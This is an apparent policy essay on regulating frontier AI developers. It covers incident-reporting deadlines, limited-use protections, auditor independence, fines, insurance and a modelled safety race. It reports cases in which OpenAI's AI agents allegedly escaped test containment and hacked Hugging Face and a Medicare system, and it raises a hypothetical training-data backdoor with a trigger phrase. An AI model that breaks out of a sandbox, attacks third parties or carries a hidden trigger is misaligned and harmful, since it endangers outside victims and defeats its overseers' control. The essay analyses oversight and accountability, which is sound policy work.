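Companies that report early will report some false alarms. Suppose Heron's company sees 40 suspicious events a month, two of which are real incidents. It still can't explain 12 of them after 48 hours, but after 15 days it has ruled out all but three. If it had to report within two days, this one company would send the regulator ten false alarms a month, compared with one if it had 15 days. If the regulator has too few staff to read the reports carefully, it may miss the two real incidents.

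A short first notice, with details to follow, reduces this burden. The American states require little more than a date, a plain description and the reason the incident qualifies, and they accept amended reports. The Cyber Resilience Act first requires an early warning with very little detail. The EU Code's initial report, however, covers seven topics, including the harm and the chain of events that led to it, which is a lot to establish in two days. Signatories can state what they don't yet know, so the report is less demanding than it looks, but a worried legal team may still spend the two days drafting it.

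A more serious objection is that a report can expose a flaw nobody has fixed yet. Each recipient could leak it, and a government database of open flaws would be an attractive target. The laws offer some protection. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a national response team can delay passing a notification to other countries' teams on security grounds, and the three states exempt incident reports from public records requests. An early notice also needn't include working attack code. Services Australia, for example, needed to know which server to check, which request to block and roughly when the agent got in.

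OpenAI's reporting system confuses, or at least makes it easy to confuse, keeping an incident from the public with keeping it from the victim. On 16 September the company published a framework for reporting misbehaving models, along with six reports. None covered the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI had known about for at least a month. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying publication is sensible while the victim's server is still open to attack, but that is no reason to delay telling the victim privately, since only the victim can secure the server.

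On balance, a deadline of 72 hours from reasonable belief seems a better general rule than 15 days from confirmation, provided the first notice is short. California's proposed 48 hours could work on the same terms, but it would do little good if companies had to complete an investigation first.

### Limiting what regulators can do with a report

Companies also fear that a report will be used to punish them. California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on the company's alleged admission that it lost control of its agents over 80 times, which probably makes other companies' lawyers more wary of reporting.

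The size of the problem depends on how likely the authorities are to find out anyway. Let F be the fines and legal costs a company faces if they learn of an incident, L the extra penalty for failing to report it, and p the chance that they find out without a report. Reporting costs the company F, while silence costs an average of p(F + L). A company that cared only about money would report if

F ≤ p(F + L).

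Suppose F is $10 million and p is 20%. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so silence costs an average of $2.2 million, while reporting costs $10 million. To make reporting cheaper, the law would have to raise the penalty for silence above $40 million or bring the cost of reporting below $2.2 million. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because companies also worry about being caught in a cover-up and employees who might speak out raise p.

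Australia's parliamentary committee on AI recommends extending "limited-use" protection to reduce the legal risk of reporting, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators couldn't impose penalties using information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. The recommendation, which isn't law, would still let regulators investigate independently and punish what they found.

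European and American rules give less protection to companies that report incidents. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts that this will hold in practice. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that response teams may share some information with the authorities that enforce the Cyber Resilience Act. New York's office must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

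The main danger of limited use is that a company could put every damaging fact into its report and then claim that regulators can't use any of them. To prevent this, the law should protect the report but not the underlying evidence. If Heron's company reported that its model had broken into a hospital, a regulator couldn't use the report as evidence in a penalty case but could demand the logs and use those. The regulator would also need permission to use the report as a lead, because otherwise it couldn't investigate an incident it knew about only from the report. Late or false reports should lose the protection, and victims should remain free to sue.

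With these conditions, the Australian proposal seems worth adopting. A regulator would lose some easy cases, but many of those would never have arisen without the proposal, because the company would have kept quiet.

### Correcting a model that people already use

If Heron runs only on the company's own servers, the company can correct it for everybody within hours. It can add a filter, switch off a function, or return customers to an earlier version while engineers work on a lasting repair. The earlier version may also have flaws, so the company has to rerun its old attacks on that version before switching back. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the EU Code may require a recall. Installed software is slower to correct because customers have to accept the update. Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act helps by requiring manufacturers to tell affected users about an exploited flaw and how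 to protect themselves.

Once the company has published Heron's weights, it can't force anyone to delete or replace them, so the effect of a correction depends on who has the old copy. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded the weights and the company discovers that an attacker had poisoned the training data, so that a trigger phrase makes Heron write insecure code. Nearly all of those people are potential victims and will want the repaired version. If the flaw is instead that Heron helps with cyberattacks, and 20 of the 10,000 are criminals, updates by the other 9,980 don't reduce the danger from those 20.

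If a flaw harms the model's own users, the company can publish a corrected version and a warning that lists the digital fingerprints of the affected files. It can ask download sites to label or remove the old files and ask cloud companies to stop serving them. It should also contact businesses that have built products on Heron, since their customers may not know which model they are using. These steps are easier if the company offered a mailing list for security notices when people first downloaded the weights.

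For a misuse gap, those steps only slow down newcomers, and the company can do more by protecting the likely targets. If the published model is good at attacking one kind of hospital software, the company can give the software's maker the test results and help it fix the flaws before attackers find them. It can also monitor software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse, as the Code suggests. This works even when the company can't see how people are using the model.

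The Code's duty to monitor a model ends when the developer stops making it available on the market. Withdrawing published weights could therefore end the duty while thousands of copies remain in use. The Cyber Resilience Act handles old products better because its reporting duties continue after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. A similar rule for published weights could require the developer to keep reporting known misuse and warning users for a fixed period after withdrawal, perhaps five years.

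## Checking compliance and making it worthwhile under competition

Most safety duties take time that a developer's rivals can use to get ahead. A developer will reliably carry them out only if someone is likely to notice when it doesn't and the penalty outweighs what it gained by skipping them.

### Who checks

Under California's SB 53, developers write their own safety frameworks, and the state can then check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), by a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach because the companies hold much of the technical expertise and nobody yet knows which rules will work. But it also recommends that California build up its supply of evaluators and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It warns that early decisions, including which companies the law covers, how detailed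 their frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape the system for years.

Compliance is easier to check when a company describes its safety measures in detail. If the company building Heron writes that it "tests for misuse before release", an inspector can confirm only that some test took place. If it writes that five outside teams will each spend 40 hours attacking the finished model, the inspector can count the hours. Companies have legal reasons to stay vague, so California will probably have to ask for this detail.

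| Who checks | What they can see | Whom they depend on | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer itself (most of SB 53) | Everything | The developer | It leaves out bad news, and readers can't tell |
| An auditor the developer hires (Illinois, from 2028) | Whatever the law and the contract require the client to show | The client, for its fee | It checks that documents exist, or softens its findings to keep the client |
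| A licensed verifier (California's SB 813; the FRONTIER Act in Congress) | The same, plus anything the licence requires | The client for its fee, the government for its licence | Developers choose the most lenient licence holder |
| An evaluator embedded in the company | Live systems, staff and unreleased models | The developer, for continued access | It sees a problem but can't publish it or stop the run |
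| A government inspector (the EU AI Office, since August 2026) | Documents and model access that it can demand by law | The government | It has too few experts and arrives after the event |

Another California bill, AB 1405, centers on a public register of AI auditors. A register makes it easier to find an auditor and to trace a bad one, but it doesn't change who pays the auditor.

Embedded evaluators have the best chance of catching a shortcut while it is happening. If testers at Heron's company went home early in June, an embedded evaluator would know that month, while an annual auditor might read the following March only that the tests had been completed. But companies currently grant this access voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI both volunteered it, and either could presumably let the agreements lapse after an awkward report. A law could fix this by giving evaluators a minimum term, a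 right to report serious problems directly to the regulator, and protection from early dismissal.

The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through appointed experts, without the developer's invitation. The European Commission can impose fines or order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers matter most when a developer refuses to cooperate. They are less useful for routine checking, because officials won't know about a skipped test unless they find it in the paperwork or somebody complains.

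### Who chooses the auditor

Some reformers want the state to assign auditors instead of letting developers choose them. The best evidence for this comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The researchers randomly selected some factories, assigned them auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

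The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assigning auditors achieved on its own. AI audits also require more judgement than measuring smoke, and a recheck wouldn't always settle who was right. Still, an AI auditor who depends on the client for next year's contract faces much the same temptation as one in Gujarat. Central payment and surprise rechecks seem worth copying along with assignment.

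The harder problem is that few people are qualified to do the audits. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and none of them is improper. But if the state excluded everyone with recent ties to any leading developer, it might have almost no one to assign. A more workable rule would bar auditors from judging a company they had worked for in the past two years and from joining a company within a year of auditing it.

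### Four ways to enforce security

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care organisations. These systems worked less well whenever one of four elements was weak: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, or the power to enforce it. The RAND study sets out four options for AI.

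| Option | How it verifies compliance | What happens to a developer that fails | RAND's rating: security / compliance / burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory government standards | Registration and an approved security plan; audits, in-person inspections and government attempts to break in | Corrective plan, rising penalties, public disclosure, suspension of operations | High / high / high |
| Authorisation to supply the federal government | An outside assessor, regular scans, incident reports | Suspension or loss of authorisation | Medium / medium / medium |
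| Certification by an industry body | An outside audit, reviewed by a committee; a public list of certified firms | Public disclosure, loss of certification | Medium-low / medium-low / low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No formal check; the government shares intelligence and offers break-in tests | Nothing formal | Low / low / low |

Nobody has tried these options on AI developers, so the ratings are judgements by researchers who reviewed other industries and interviewed experts. The researchers also assumed that each option would work roughly as designed, but compulsory standards with too few inspectors could easily achieve less than a well-run industry scheme.

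Competition weakens the second and third options, because a developer can leave whenever compliance threatens its position in the race. How much this matters depends on what the developer would lose by leaving. If Heron's company sold $600 million of services a year to federal agencies, losing its authorisation for a year could cost it a lot, but the threat wouldn't deter it if it sold them almost nothing. An industry certificate is an even weaker incentive unless customers or insurers insist on it. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous AI is and how far market incentives can be trusted. Those incentives probably aren't enough to protect weights that a state might steal and use against other people, so compulsory standards seem the right choice there despite their cost.

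### When a fine costs less than the delay

The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in about 26 minutes. European fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which for the same developer would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue.

If skipping a month of testing gains the company $200 million, a single $1 million fine won't deter it even if the regulator always finds out. The larger fine deters it only if the chance of detection, p, satisfies

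p × $600 million > $200 million,

so detection has to be likelier than one in three. The less likely detection is, the larger the fine must be.

| Chance of detection | Fine that cancels a $200 million gain | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4 billion | 20% |
| 10% | $2 billion | 10% |
| One in three | $600 million | 3% |
| 90% | $222 million | 1.1% |

Better checking can therefore replace bigger fines. If an embedded evaluator would almost certainly notice a missing month, a fine of 1.1% is enough. With self-reporting, the chance of detection might be only 5%, and the fine would have to be far above anything in current law.

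Making the company repay its gain also helps, but only alongside a substantial fine. If the company must repay the $200 million and pay the $600 million fine, a 25% chance of detection is enough. If it must repay the gain and pay only $1 million more, it comes out ahead on average unless the chance of detection is above 99.5%, because it risks only $1 million for a chance to keep $200 million.

Small penalties can deter more than this arithmetic suggests. A company that cheats on safety may lose customers and staff, and an executive who signs a false report might worry more about prosecution than about the company's finances. Many companies also obey laws without calculating whether it pays. But other factors weaken penalties. Regulators may rarely impose the 3% maximum, appeals can delay payment for years, and a developer that spends billions before it has much revenue would pay very little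 under a percentage rule. The EU partly addresses this last problem by setting the maximum at 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The $200 million gain is the most uncertain figure. In Gan's baseline, a month's delay reduces a developer's expected reward by 2.75% if it waits alone. At that rate, a gain of $200 million implies an expected reward of about $7.3 billion, which seems low for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. If the expected reward were $100 billion, skipping the delay would gain the developer $2.75 billion, and a $600 million fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. Gan's rate comes from an assumed race, so it may be much too high, but a regulator can't safely assume that a fine of 3% of annual revenue is enough.

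Of the penalties available, a forced delay seems the best suited to a race, because it costs a company more when the time gained by breaking the rules is worth more. Suppose a company that is caught skipping a month of testing must stop new training and releases for three months. With a one-in-three chance of detection, the expected delay is one month, which cancels the gain whether a month is worth $200 million or $2.75 billion. The match is only approximate, because the third month of a stop may cost more than the first. The order should still allow existing services and security fixes, so that customers don't suffer for the developer's violation.

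### California's case against OpenAI

Older, more general laws can cover conduct that AI laws miss. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other escapes, the complaint's title page listed the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53.

The first claim concerns unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while knowingly running dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The second claim is that this testing endangered a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential damage to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society from unsafe testing. OpenAI could reasonably answer that testing hacking ability protects the public, because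 developers need to know what a model can do before releasing it. That would defend testing in general, but not necessarily the sandbox OpenAI used.

California is seeking court orders, civil penalties, the return of money or property obtained through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the orders would require OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI says it has already strengthened its safeguards, so an order might do less to change its systems than to stop it from weakening them later. OpenAI could not justify violating the order by pointing to a rival's progress.

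The penalties depend almost entirely on how a court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees.

| If each of these were one violation | Number | Total for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Times OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agents in the Hugging Face attack | About 700 | $3.5 million |
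| Actions Hugging Face recorded | 17,613 | $88 million |

A court could also count misleading statements, or the people who relied on them, which might produce a far larger total. If it didn't, the penalties would matter less to OpenAI than the orders and the claim on its profits. But those profits may be hard to calculate, because the research model that did most of the damage never had a paying customer. The state would have to show that unsafe testing helped OpenAI earn money from something else.

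OpenAI's main reply is that every leading developer has the same problem. If true, this weakens the claim that OpenAI behaved worse than its competitors, but it is not a defense against the claim that its testing was dangerous.

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated with the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) adds that, according to the attorney general's office, OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions" about the attacks. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively and would continue to do so. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he calls its wider response to the attack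 "extensive and transparent". No court has ruled on the dispute, and the state still has to prove its allegations.

California had first tried negotiating with OpenAI. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions from OpenAI after an investigation of about a year and a half into its restructuring, including one to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Nine months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A promise to prioritise safety is hard to enforce because an outsider can't easily tell which decision broke it. If OpenAI had instead promised not to start any hacking test without a tested way to stop it, compliance would have been much easier to check.

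The lawsuit could discourage companies from publishing research as well as from reporting incidents. The attorney general cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks and its research on how models become harder to supervise as they improve. This is fair evidence that the company understood the danger, but it gives other developers' lawyers a reason to discourage frank research. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring every developer to publish such findings, so that staying silent would no longer be safer.

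### Other claims, and an offence of failing to prevent harm

*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes eight further state lawsuits against OpenAI, all filed on 14 October. The states allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. Consumer law fits these claims because the people harmed were customers. It fits Hugging Face's situation less naturally, since Hugging Face was harmed by a test it had no part in.

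People who sue for compensation face other obstacles. OpenAI has asked a federal judge to dismiss 41 lawsuits over a school shooting in Canada, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that the company should have alerted police when its safety system flagged the attacker's account. OpenAI replies that it had no duty to warn, that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech, and that ChatGPT is a "dynamic" online service rather than a product, so product liability law doesn't apply. If courts accept the last argument, people harmed by a hosted model would have to rely on other claims, such as negligence, while people harmed by installed software might still have a product claim. That distinction would be odd, because a developer has more control over a model on its own servers.

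Australia is considering a suggested criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would avoid some of these arguments. Britain and Australia already have such an offence for foreign bribery. If someone pays a bribe on a company's behalf, the company is guilty unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent it. Applied to AI, the offence could make a developer liable when its AI agent broke into a hospital, even if nobody at the company intended it. The developer would then have to produce evidence of its precautions, which it can do much more easily than a prosecutor can prove they were missing.

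The offence would work best if the regulator published definite duties, such as having a tested sandbox and a named person able to stop the run. A developer could then prepare its defence before the test began. If the law said only "adequate procedures", the developer would find out what was adequate when it was tried in court. Investigators should still check whether the company did what its records describe, because the offence also rewards companies for producing paperwork.

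### When insurers could act as regulators

An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its clients and charge careless ones more. This could bring in inspectors whom the state doesn't have to pay, but only if several conditions hold.

For insurance to work, the law has to make developers liable for harm to outsiders, since otherwise they have little to insure against. It probably also has to make insurance compulsory, because a small developer that would go bankrupt before paying the damages from a serious accident has little reason to buy cover. Insurers need to see which precautions developers take and estimate how much each one reduces claims, which is difficult when there have been so few claims. The possible losses must also be small enough for insurers to pay.

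Insurance discounts may be too small to persuade a company to delay a release for more testing. Suppose an extra month of testing lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Expected claims fall by $10 million, so the insurer could offer a discount of about that size. A company that would gain $200 million by skipping the month would refuse it. For the discount to reach $200 million, the testing would have to cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point, and private insurers might not cover a loss that large for one client.

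Insurance therefore seems more promising for cheap precautions, such as keeping proper logs or testing the emergency stop. For larger losses, the United States requires nuclear power plant operators to buy private insurance and then share the cost of a major accident, up to a legal limit. A similar pool for AI would make each developer pay part of the cost of a rival's accident, giving it a financial reason to care about the rival's precautions. The pool still wouldn't work for catastrophes that destroyed the companies in it.

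### Safety duties while the race continues

Developers could meet all their safety duties and still race each other. When Gan requires all three developers in the baseline model to spend 25% of their computing power on safety research instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. If they also had to follow a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4.1%.

The quota alone achieves so much less for two reasons. In the model, safety research has diminishing returns, so five times the computing power produces knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. The extra knowledge also makes speed less dangerous, so developers go faster, raising the share of computing power that goes to building stronger AI models from 50% to 75%.

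The same thing happens if better audits make safety research more productive. If the research produced 25% more knowledge and developers kept their old pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But developers speed up, so the probability falls only to 66%.

The 53.6% figure is partly a result of the model leaving out income from customers. The developers in the model put 25% of their computing power into safety and 75% into stronger models, which leaves none for customers. Real companies need that income, so they would probably speed up less. A quota of 10%, which still leaves some computing power for customers, brings the probability down to 67.5%.

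In this scenario, safety quotas bring an enormous benefit by reducing the danger from 75% to 53.6%. But no government should accept the danger that remains, and nearly all of it would disappear if the developers slowed down together.

One careful developer can't achieve as much alone as a common rule would. If one of the three slows to the rule's pace, its rivals reduce the share they devote to stronger models from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. If the developer slows down less, the effect is smaller.

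| Share of computing power the careful developer spends on stronger models | Its rivals' response (from 50%) | Catastrophe if it acts alone | Catastrophe if all three do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Restraint by one developer can even make rivals speed up. For small changes in pace, Gan finds that rivals slow down only if the prize for winning is large compared with the business each surviving developer keeps anyway. The prize must be more than three times as large with three developers, and more than eight times as large with four. Below those thresholds, rivals speed up. A company that slows down alone, hoping to set an example, is therefore taking a considerable risk.

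### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agrees to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
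- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which reviews what the other layers find.

The signatories also plan to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, although it suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. It doesn't require the companies to publish audit results, and it doesn't limit how fast they develop new models.

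In Gan's model, the accord wouldn't slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much from speeding up. It could still reduce the danger by improving safety work, within the limits of the quota results. Making the four layers compulsory would stop companies from dropping them, but each company would still set its own pace.

That conclusion follows because the model treats safety effort and speed as separate. A single duty can affect both. For example, requiring a month of testing before every release also sets a modest speed limit for all developers. The accord would do more if its auditors could delay a release or a training run until the developer had fixed a serious gap.

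The AI Futures Project, which supplied Gan's scenario, estimated that having outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government cap it would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The 40% figure is the forecasters' judgement, and Gan's model uses it as an input, so Gan's calculations don't confirm it. Still, the estimate suggests that an enforced cap could achieve much more than an audit that is only reported to the board.

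Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is easier when firms can see each other's progress. Gan's model also leaves out this restraint. The accord's auditors could support it by confirming to every signatory that the others were keeping to an agreed testing period, but they couldn't do this if their results stayed private.

Regular meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns, because companies that agree to delay products can harm their customers. Gan notes that the US Justice Department judges qualifying joint work on standards by weighing its effects instead of banning it. An agreement on how to test for dangerous abilities is much easier to defend than one on prices. An agreement to develop models more slowly is harder to classify. A limit set by the government would be legally safer for the companies than one they negotiated among themselves, but it would still require inspections,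 since a developer that secretly broke it could get ahead of its competitors.

### Small firms, foreign rivals and regulators without experts

Compliance costs burden small companies most. A $5 million annual audit takes 0.025% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one earning $50 million. Large developers may welcome expensive paperwork that keeps new competitors out. Mitch and colleagues recommend adjusting requirements to each organisation's risk and capacity. For AI, a small developer with limited capacity could reasonably receive free testing tools or submit a shorter report, but it should still have to protect dangerous weights properly, because thieves can do as much damage with weights from a small company as with those from a large one.

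In Gan's model, having fewer developers would also slow the race. That doesn't justify rules designed to drive companies out, because that would give the remaining companies more power over customers and the regulator.

The objection about foreign competitors is strongest against limits on speed. Gan's calculation covers only domestic developers. If a capable foreign developer ignored a common rule, the developers who obeyed it would be in much the same position as the single careful company, falling behind for only part of the benefit. The EU can apply its rules to foreign developers that sell models in Europe, but not to those that develop models elsewhere and never sell them in Europe. A strict speed limit therefore needs either an international agreement that inspectors can verify or a large enough lead over every developer the limit doesn't cover.

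Duties to protect weights are different, because a developer that leaves its weights exposed may be giving its work to foreign rivals. Containment has little to do with national advantage. OpenAI's agents attacked an American company and an Australian government website, and stopping them sooner would hardly have helped a foreign competitor.

Regulators' lack of expertise is a more practical obstacle. An inspector who can't tell a serious red-team exercise from a staged one will approve both. This is another reason inspectors need the power to order tests and hire specialists, instead of relying on what the developer chooses to explain. A 0.1% levy on one company's annual revenue of $20 billion would raise $20 million a year, enough for about 50 specialists at $400,000 each, including their computing costs. Persuading 50 people to leave the developers, or keeping them from going back, would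 be harder than raising the money, so the regulator should also train its own.
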